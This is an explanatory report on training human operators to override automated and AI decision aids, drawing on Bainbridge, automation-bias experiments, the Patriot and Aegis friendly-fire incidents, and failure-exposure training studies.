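# Training and certifying the operators who supervise AI decision aids

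## What an operator must be able to do to override a decision aid

A decision aid is software that detects a situation, classifies it or recommends an action while a person keeps the authority to decide. Air-defense crews use them to tell hostile aircraft from friendly ones, radiologists use them to find bleeding on head scans, and control-room staff in refineries and power stations use them to diagnose faults. Decision aids include both machine-learning models and older automation with fixed rules. The operator is the person who supervises the aid and can reject its output. Overriding an aid means rejecting, changing or stopping what it recommends or is about to do.

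Engineers use the term supervisory control when a machine acts or recommends and a person monitors and intervenes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that those who propose human oversight as a safeguard seldom specify what it should consist of. Their framework describes a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. Dividing that loop into slightly smaller steps makes it easier to see where training can help.

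### The steps of an override

In a hypothetical case, a refinery is starting up a distillation column, and the gauge for the liquid level at the bottom has stuck at a low reading. The decision aid relies on that gauge, so it recommends closing the outlet valve to let the level rise. But the column is already filling, with 50 cubic metres an hour going in and 30 coming out. If the operator accepts the recommendation, liquid will reach the vapour line at the top in about twelve minutes. She should reject it and cut the feed.

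The operator must first notice that something is wrong. The level reading has not moved for twenty minutes, but she may miss this because her screens have been quiet since midnight. In *Ironies of Automation*, which researchers on AI oversight still cite, Bainbridge (1983) drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a source on which very little happens. An instructor can teach the operator which readings should move together but cannot extend that half hour. A night of false alarms makes her less likely to notice the problem because it causes alarm fatigue.

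She then needs evidence that does not come from the aid or its source. Flow meters on the feed and the outlet would provide it. If the feed meter reads fifty and the outlet meter reads thirty, the level must be rising. A poorly trained operator may instead open the trend chart for the level, see a flat line and take it as confirmation, although the chart uses the same stuck gauge. Training can correct that mistake, but it cannot help if the outlet has no flow meter. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat the availability of information as a separate condition from the overseer's ability to detect and interpret it.

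When the gauge and the flow meter disagree, the operator has to judge which one to believe, because either can fail. To do that, she needs to know how this type of gauge fails and what a column normally does at start-up. Training can help most with this knowledge of the plant, but knowledge may not be enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, notes in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that people who feel less expert than a system tend to defer to it.

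By now the operator has used five of her twelve minutes. Practice makes her faster at what remains, and Bainbridge thought that heavily practised manual responses could "buy time" if a failure develops slowly enough. Bainbridge saw no human remedy for failures that run their course within a few seconds. She argued that the response to these has to be automatic, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not exist.

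Finally, the operator needs the authority to act. An operator may hesitate to depart from the aid's recommendation if site rules require the shift supervisor's consent and the supervisor complained the last time she asked for it. Poland's public employment service had a similar problem between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisors had the formal power to change the category, but according to the EDPS, heavy workloads and a lack of clear guidelines held them back, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Better training for the advisors would not have removed these obstacles.

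The legal and psychological literature gives a similar list. The EDPS takes four necessary conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024): a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. An instructor can work on the operator's intentions and understanding of the information, but the system's builder and the employer control most of the rest. A meaningful override requires knowledge, information, time and authority together, and the operator must also override mostly when the aid is wrong.

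### Errors, warnings and trust

Automation bias is the tendency to give an aid's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It can lead operators to follow a wrong recommendation (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (an omission error). The operator at the column would make a commission error by closing the valve.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. One group had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do, while the other had only the instruments. The aided students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments never were. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The aided students overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid missed, against 0.18 in the unaided group,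 and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, but the aid hurt their performance when it failed, which is when an operator must be able to override it.

The participants were students who had done two five-minute practice runs, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a professional would err. But professionals can also be misled. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

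The same commission error can have different causes. An operator who never looks at the flow meters is complacent, because she checks the aid less than its real error rate warrants. Another may look at the meters, see that they conflict with the aid, and follow the aid anyway. Skitka ran further studies to separate these two causes. The difference matters to trainers because drills in checking don't help an operator who already checks and then disregards the result.

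*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the aid warns. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, is not acting when the aid is silent. Compliance makes sense to the extent that warnings are usually genuine, and reliance to the extent that silence usually means all is well. Excessive compliance leads to commission errors, and excessive reliance to omission errors. A course that teaches staff to double-check every alarm therefore addresses compliance, but may not change their habit of relaxing when no alarm sounds.

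Most authors use "reliance" more broadly, for depending on the aid in either way. Lee and See do so in their influential 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, and distinguish reliance from trust. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the risk. Reliance is behaviour, and it may not match the person's trust because workload, lack of time and self-confidence can also affect it.

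Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is poor when a large change in the automation's capability produces only a small change in trust. Trust is specific when it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than just to the system as a whole.

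Specificity is probably the property of trust that matters most for overriding. If the refinery's aid is right 99% of the time in steady running but 70% of the time during start-up, an operator whose trust matches the yearly average will trust it too much during start-up. Trust calibration therefore has to mean matching reliance to reliability *in the case at hand*. Lee and See also describe what such trust can rest on: the automation's record (performance), how its algorithms work (process) and what its designers built it to do (purpose). The aid reads the level from a single gauge, which is a fact about process, and an operator who knew this would have had a reason to check.

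Attitudes are a poor guide to what people will do, however. The students who used an aid in Skitka's study estimated that its instructions were about 82% reliable, below the true figure of 94%, yet they followed two thirds of its wrong instructions. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. To know whether operators will catch an aid's errors, a trainer has to watch them work with it.

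### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. Automation thus removes the easy parts of the work and leaves the operator with the rare hard part, while taking away the daily practice that the hard part requires.

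She observed that an experienced manual operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, whereas a novice makes it swing around the target. These skills of timing deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". If the process swings after such an operator takes over, they cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own poor control. Takeover also requires more skill than average because it usually happens when something has gone wrong.

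Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way, because people retrieve well only what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace regular use, because trainees understand and remember little theory without practical exercises. Operators also rely on a mental picture of the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who takes over from automation at short notice has to decide without it. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

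She also argues that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". If the computer is used because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If it is used because human judgment is not good enough, nobody can say which of its decisions the human should accept.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Because nobody can simulate unknown faults, training should teach general strategies. She found it odd to train operators to follow procedures and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the procedures lack. She advised against making the computer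 fail more often just to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. She also observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

The argument about mechanisms is persuasive, but it includes no figures for how fast skill fades or how much practice would preserve it. It also fits some jobs better than others, because a plant operator may go months without touching a valve, while a radiologist with an aid still looks at scans all day.

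### Why a count of overrides says little

An employer can't tell how well its operators override a decision aid just by counting overrides, because an override can correct an error or create one. Two rates distinguish the two. The catch rate is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that the operator overrides, and the false override rate is the share of its right recommendations that the operator overrides. Suppose two operators, A and B, each handle 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

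| | Aid wrong (50) | Aid right (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator overrides | A: 40, B: 10 | A: 20, B: 50 |
| Operator follows | A: 10, B: 40 | A: 930, B: 900 |

Operators A and B each overrode the aid 60 times. A overrode 80% of the aid's wrong recommendations and about 2% of its right ones, while B overrode 20% of the wrong ones and about 5% of the right ones. Because right recommendations were so much more common than wrong ones, five out of six of B's overrides were mistakes.

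Real data can look like B's. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The experimental conditions changed how often people followed the AI but did not detectably change how often people overrode it when it was wrong.

Several researchers treat the problem as one of signal detection, the statistical theory of telling a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice-taking and separates discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, from bias, a general lean towards accepting or rejecting. The usual index of discrimination, d′, is the catch rate minus the false override rate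 after converting each to a standard normal score:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

It is about 2.9 for A and 0.8 for B. It is zero for someone who overrides at random, however often. A warning to "be more sceptical of the AI" may shift only the bias, in which case both rates rise together.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. A person who accepts everything from an aid that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time, but with a catch rate of zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, likewise notes that going along with an accurate system gives good results without showing that the person can recognise an error. Skitka's students caught about 35% of the wrong instructions, which Skitka could measure because she had planted the errors. In ordinary service, somebody has to establish afterwards which recommendations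 were wrong, and if the aid errs twice a year, one operator's record will never contain enough cases to judge by.

### Five views and three disputes

There are five main views on how to get operators to catch an aid's errors without overriding its good recommendations. The first is that operators must stay able to do the job without the aid. The Patriot missile batteries' shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 did much to strengthen this case. Advocates of failure-exposure training want operators to practise on the aid's own mistakes and get feedback. Others want operators to hold a license and pass a retest at fixed intervals to keep it. Many human-factors specialists reply that employers should fix the alarms, displays and workload first, because training can't make up for a job that nobody could do well. The fifth view is that people already override accurate aids too often, and that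 employers should allow fewer overrides.

These views differ on three questions of fact. The first is how fast unused skills fade, which determines how much effort it takes to keep operators able to work unaided and how often to retest them. The second is whether training stops people from following wrong advice. If it does so only weakly, the case for redesigning the job or restricting overrides is stronger. The third is whether anyone can test the ability to override, since real errors are rare and people who expect a test may behave differently, and a license has little value if that ability can't be tested.

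## The case for keeping operators able to work without the aid

People who want operators to keep their unaided skills argue that a missile crew needs its own way of judging what an aircraft is if it is to reject the computer's classification. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's Patriot air-defense system for more than 35 years and came to agree. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) concluded that a weapon with automated functions becomes "a de facto fully automated system" when its crew has had too little training. The crew has the authority to override the software but no independent grounds for doing so, so in practice it follows the software. American policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but in Hawley's experience officials accepted little more than a "warm body" at the console.

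Operators may need unaided skills even for tasks they cannot do manually. Hawley accepts that nobody can intercept a ballistic missile by hand, because the engagement is too fast and too complicated, but he wants Patriot crews to be able to understand the air battle for themselves. That includes knowing where the software tends to make mistakes and what it will do next in its current setting.

### Patriot's two modes

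The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 to defend against aircraft and later adapted it to ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one by speed, position, electronic emissions and response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. This signal is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. An officer and an enlisted assistant supervise each battery from a van, and a battalion post coordinates several batteries.

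In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out and ranks the threats but fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who hesitates allows the launch.

Hawley traces much of the trouble to the origin of the automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the designers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to mistake for one another. Its algorithms were "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, and the Army's first guidance was not to use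 it.

During the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the Patriot missile system's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came away confident in the system, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had hit. Over the following years, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002 official guidance made automatic the default mode.

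### The two shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The software classified the first aircraft, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and would have been heading for the battery itself. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire on such a missile in self-defense. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for matching equipment to the soldiers who use it.) They did not reject the classification, and their missile destroyed the aircraft.

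Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. This would have to be the Tornado, since the battery that fired on the second aircraft was in automatic mode. If so, the Tornado is the better evidence for Hawley's claim, because the system required a human decision and the operator confirmed the system's mistake.

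After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Crews left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This makeshift safeguard contributed to the loss of the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18. Radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion post wanted the batteries only to prepare, and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or did not remember that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become available fired. The interceptor was designed to switch on its own seeker as it approached the target. Since there was no ballistic missile, the seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

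An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot, then withdrew the crews' authority to fire even in self-defense, and they did not fire again in the campaign.

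The F/A-18 shootdown supports the argument for unaided skill less clearly than the Tornado shootdown does. The tactical director lost track of what the system would do when he changed one setting, rather than accepting a recommendation to fire. Better knowledge of Patriot would have helped him, but so would a control that let him prepare a launcher without firing it.

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were wrongful. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 50%. These figures also can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because a wrong classification that a crew rejected would not appear among the 11.

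### What the inquiries found about training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. Much of the public evidence about Patriot training comes from this one team because the boards' reports are classified. Hawley had been warning the Army against automatic mode since 1992.

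The Army's board criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgment, and considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that the Army taught soldiers to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, as a series of tasks with a standard for each. A soldier could meet every standard and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole.

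The drills also left out the system's known faults. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor included it in operator training. Crews still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Hawley described the prevailing culture as one of "trusting the system without question". An operator trained in that culture had little reason to use any of his ten seconds to look for contrary evidence.

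Courses were short as well. Hawley and colleagues compared the time it took to qualify on Patriot in the US Army with the time it took to qualify in two similar jobs.

| Operator | Time to qualify | How they spend it |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | About 4 months on a course, then as little as 4 in a unit |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | Nearly 5 months on a course, more than half of it on maintenance topics, then as little as 4 in a unit |
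| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with service in a unit, first as an enlisted operator |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then a supervised apprenticeship |

The team also cited a rule of thumb from research on complex skills in general, that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. The comparison with Israeli crews and air traffic controllers is suggestive, but the team did not report how often either group makes the kind of error that Patriot crews made, or claim that either organisation had found the right length of training.

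Even a longer course would have helped little while the Army kept moving people to new positions. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes Patriot units as very turbulent. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan caused some of the turnover, but a considerable part came from the ordinary personnel system, which made it hard to keep anyone in one position long enough to become competent. Inexperienced soldiers often held key posts in the chain of command.

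The Army's certificates hid some of this inexperience. Patriot crews work through a numbered series of tests called gunnery tables, and Table VIII was the entry standard for an operational crew. People in the units told the researchers that it amounted to a "learners permit". *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes one battalion that expected soldiers to reach Table VIII within 180 days of arrival and Table XII, the last formal level, within 270. A crew at Table VIII could handle a clear-cut battle but might struggle with an ambiguous one. Hawley and Mares advised commanders not to treat certified crews as qualified crews.

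### Hard cases and longer postings

The laboratory's two main recommendations were to redesign the operators' role so that they really control engagements, and to raise their expertise. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, supported both and called for training with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

Hawley and colleagues divided the training into two stages. Crews would first build routine expertise by practising ordinary battles until they mastered the basics. They would then develop adaptive expertise, the ability to recognise when a situation no longer fits the drill and work out what to do. The second stage requires many varied scenarios, since trainees start to recognise and "game" a scenario after about three uses. It also requires an expert who watches closely and explains afterwards why each decision was right or wrong.

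Replaying the 2003 incidents in training would not be enough. If instructors add a false missile track to the syllabus, crews learn to spot that particular track, and it no longer surprises them. The team wanted trainees to treat such cases as examples of a wider class of failure and to stay wary of the system without rejecting it wholesale. They conceded that even well-prepared operators might not manage that balance.

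Under the proposed assessment, examiners would judge a crew on whole battles of known difficulty against a stated standard, instead of adding up passes on separate tasks. Courses would last as long as people needed to reach that standard. Operators would then stay in post for longer, perhaps like the Army's warrant officer pilots, who make a career of flying while other officers move on to staff jobs and command.

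Hawley and colleagues also asked whether operators must first learn the job on less automated equipment. They cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that "smart" technology can disable existing expertise, slow newcomers' learning and teach them passive habits. For example, a display that filters out raw data may keep a new operator from ever learning which patterns distinguish an aircraft from a missile. This is probably the best reason for practice without the aid, rather than just more practice. But the team listed the question as one for research, and the later Patriot work did not answer it.

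### What changed, and what did not

The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator's explicit consent to each engagement. This replaced the risky practice of putting launchers on standby. The Army also changed the chain of command to increase oversight of decisions to fire, and it accepted that the system can be wrong. Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches operators how to query the system about its classifications.

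The deeper reforms made less progress. In 2005 and 2006 Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for a test of new Patriot software meant to correct the faults of 2003. The unit completed its training events but did not reach the performance objectives. In the test, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The team later demonstrated expertise-focused training with soldiers from an operational unit. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, the results were positive, but the Army adopted the training equipment and did little about the method of instruction, which the team considered the most important part.

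Later research found many of the same weaknesses. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) found that Patriot training still concentrated on individual tasks and paid too little attention to how crews coordinate their work or interpret the automation's output. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses had not become much longer and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

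Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, averaging 6.9 out of 8, so the soldiers evidently agreed with Hawley that crews need deeper knowledge. Automation bias ranked second to last, averaging 3.0, but this is only limited reassurance because people who trust a system too much may not notice that they do. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system, were more worried about automation bias than the other groups were, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The 15 operators had an average of 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the trainers.

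The Patriot history is good evidence that crews with shallow training fail to correct the system. The Army never adopted the full programme, so the history is much weaker evidence that crews with two or three years of demanding practice would succeed.

### The comparison with Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system does for warships much what Patriot does for ground forces, which allows a rough comparison. In one setting it alerts the crew to a threat and leaves the launch to them, and in another it fires by itself unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that the Army organised itself around trust in the machine and the Navy around human judgment. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual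 warns them that the IFF equipment may be faulty and makes the watch team responsible for identifying the track correctly.

The Navy's approach had already failed once, in the opposite way to Patriot. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft, in effect overriding the aid. Operators who rely on their own judgment can also be wrong under stress.

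The Navy responded with more than ten years of research on decision-making. Hawley and Mares draw three lessons from it: good decisions depend on an accurate picture of the situation, crews must practise adapting to ambiguous events, and they must practise as a team. The Navy therefore came to view training much as Hawley does.

Kahn and colleagues describe the two services' policies and a few accidents but do not report how often either service's crews catch or miss errors. The conditions also differ, since a cruiser has more people to assign to a doubtful track than a Patriot van, which has two operators. Kahn and colleagues explain how an institution can encourage or discourage overrides, but they therefore do not show that the Navy's crews perform better.

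### USS Gettysburg

A month after that study appeared, on 22 December 2024, the Aegis crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* in the Red Sea mistook a Navy F/A-18F fighter for an enemy and shot it down. The fighter was from the cruiser's own carrier strike group. A second aircraft had a near miss. Nobody died or suffered a major injury.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The sailors on watch did not know that the ship's identification equipment was failing. They relied too heavily on the data on their displays, and the crew did not challenge one another enough. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: a lack of integrated training opportunities, a lack of cohesion across the strike group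 and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Retraining followed.

This case weakens the idea that the Navy had found a lasting solution to automation bias. Its doctrine favoured human judgment and its manuals had warned about faulty identification equipment for decades, yet a crew still trusted its screens too much. The case fits Hawley's argument better, because the crew lacked recent practice with the aircraft it had to recognise. Such practice has to be local, since sailors who are expert in Aegis may still not know the habits of the pilots and ships around them.

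Better training could have addressed how little the crew members challenged one another. Airlines and air traffic control centres use crew resource management, which trains teams to share information and question one another, and Hawley and colleagues had recommended something similar for Patriot. Instructors could also have drilled the watch to check the state of its equipment and look for evidence beyond the display. Joint exercises with the carrier's aircraft might also have prevented the error, but only the commanders who decide where a ship sails could have provided them.

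Training could not have repaired the identification equipment or let the watch know that it was failing. A hypothetical example shows how much knowing about a fault can matter. Suppose that one in ten approaching aircraft is hostile and that hostile aircraft never answer the IFF signal. If the equipment works and only 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, a silent aircraft has about a 92% chance of being hostile. If a fault makes half of the friendly aircraft appear silent, the chance falls to about 18%. The display looks the same in both cases, so even an excellent operator who does not know about the fault will assume the equipment works and overestimate the chance that the aircraft is hostile.

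Training could have addressed some causes of the 2003 shootdowns but not others. Instructors could have taught the crew that shot down the Tornado that Patriot sometimes mistakes aircraft for missiles, and could have taught the tactical director what automatic mode does when a launcher becomes ready. They could not have removed the radar interference or given the first crew more than ten seconds to decide, and even an expert crew might not have found enough contrary evidence in that time.

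### Hawley's own doubts

Hawley became less optimistic over his career. Simulator sessions are the usual remedy for the loss of hands-on skill, but he considers them poor preparation for extreme situations, which are the ones in which the crew has to intervene. Besides Bainbridge's point that nobody can simulate unknown faults, the 2006 report gives two reasons from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Instructors may be able to predict a fault without knowing how the system will behave when it occurs, and an abnormal event becomes routine if it is rehearsed often enough.

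By 2017 Hawley was also no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon. The supervisor must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, then accurately understand a complex situation within seconds. People do both badly, and Hawley concludes that reliable supervision of such a system is in many respects an "unreasonable performance expectation".

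This weakens his case more than he acknowledges. If nobody can define adequate training, an army cannot know when its crews have had enough, and any crew can be called "inadequately trained" after an accident. The argument is most secure as a claim about a minimum: crews who cannot judge a track for themselves will catch the system's errors only by luck. It is unknown how far training can improve crews beyond that minimum.

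Hawley does not recommend that armies give up automatic modes. In a mass attack by ballistic missiles, a crew that insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed. He recommends that crews learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely, and that developers test it with expert operators early enough to change the design. Even then, he expects some friendly-fire incidents, because the machines still need human intervention at critical moments and people are poorly suited to providing it.

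## The case for training operators on the aid's own errors

An operator who can do the job unaided may still accept wrong advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, taught 56 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand in a simulated life-support plant. Fourteen then continued without help, and 13 of them correctly identified one particular fault. The other 42 had a decision aid that misdiagnosed the same fault, and 18 accepted its diagnosis. All 42 had been explicitly warned that the aid could be wrong and told to check it.

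Supporters of failure-exposure training argue that operators miss an aid's errors because they have seen too few of them. Users of a good aid see hundreds of successes and hardly any failures, so they overestimate it and do not know what its errors look like. A warning in a briefing does little to counter that experience. Patriot crews did not get even a warning, because the Army left the software's known misclassifications out of their training. Supporters therefore want operators to encounter the aid's errors in training, where missing one harms nobody.

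Experiments from 2026 suggest that people who oversee AI models have the same difficulty. In one, *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes delivered work with a silent defect. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defect. Some ran only generic checks, and some had evidence of the defect but misread it. These results favour practice on specific errors over a general instruction to be careful, although the experiment did not test any training.

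Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their catch rate was therefore 39% and their false override rate 23%, which gives a d′ of about 0.5, lower than that of the hypothetical operator B. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had AI assistance, even when their overall accuracy rose.

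### How the training works

The instructor first teaches trainees to do the task by hand, since they cannot recognise a wrong diagnosis without knowing what a right one looks like. She then explains what the aid does, warns them that it can fail, and gives them realistic cases to work through using it. Most of the aid's recommendations are right, but a few are wrong, and the trainees do not know which. After each block of cases, she tells them which errors they caught, which they missed and, ideally, which right recommendations they rejected. They then repeat the exercise with new cases.

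Trainees need feedback because one who accepts a wrong recommendation and never finds out will count it as another success for the aid. Practice without feedback could therefore increase the trust it is supposed to correct. Ordinary work often lacks prompt feedback too. For example, a radiologist may not learn for months that a scan she passed as clear showed a tumour.

### The AutoCAMS experiments

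Much of the evidence comes from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, which used AutoCAMS, a simulator of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within range until a valve leaks or a sensor fails. A decision aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends what to do. Student operators can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They have to click to see each reading, which disappears after ten seconds, so the click log shows what they looked at and when. They also have two small side tasks, so checking competes with other work, as it does in a control room.

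Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 students and excluded one from the analysis for not following the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, after a warning that the aid could fail, they practised with it on ten faults. The aid handled all ten correctly for half of the students but failed to flag two for the other half. The second group had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute unit.

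The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and then failed to flag the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only heard the warning missed that fault, compared with two of the eleven who had experienced such failures in training. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with groups this small, the true difference could be much smaller.

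The log supports the explanation that training changed how the students monitored the plant. Students who had experienced the aid's misses in training looked at about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with about 14 for the others.

When the aid failed to flag another fault three faults later, the gap had disappeared, with 22% of the warned students missing the fault against 18% of those with the training. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. So the training's benefit was to prepare students for the first failure. This matters little where a first failure is visible and harmless, since operators will learn from it anyway, but it matters a great deal for a Patriot crew, who may shoot down a friendly aircraft the first time the aid fails.

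On the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm correctly but named the wrong cause, and 17 of the 23 students (74%) followed the false diagnosis. The two groups did about equally badly. Most of the students who followed the false diagnosis had not checked every reading they needed, but about a fifth had checked all the readings that disproved it.

### Why the benefit did not spread

In a companion experiment by the same group, the failures in training were false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues reported that students who had experienced these failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards than students who had only heard a warning. But the students who had experienced the failures did not look at more readings while the aid was silent. Across the two experiments, each kind of failure improved checking only of the function that had failed.

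One reason to train operators on the aid's own errors is that checking after an alarm and checking during silence are separate habits, as in Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. At a refinery, for example, drills with missed alarms would teach an operator to check her flow meters when no alarm has sounded, but would do little to make her question a recommendation to close a valve.

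The students' conclusion was also reasonable, because the aid had missed two faults in training but every diagnosis it gave had been right. Bahner and colleagues interpret the result as an example of the specific trust that Lee and See consider desirable, since the students came to trust one function less without losing trust in the other. But an operator whose trust is specific will learn only about the failures that the instructor includes.

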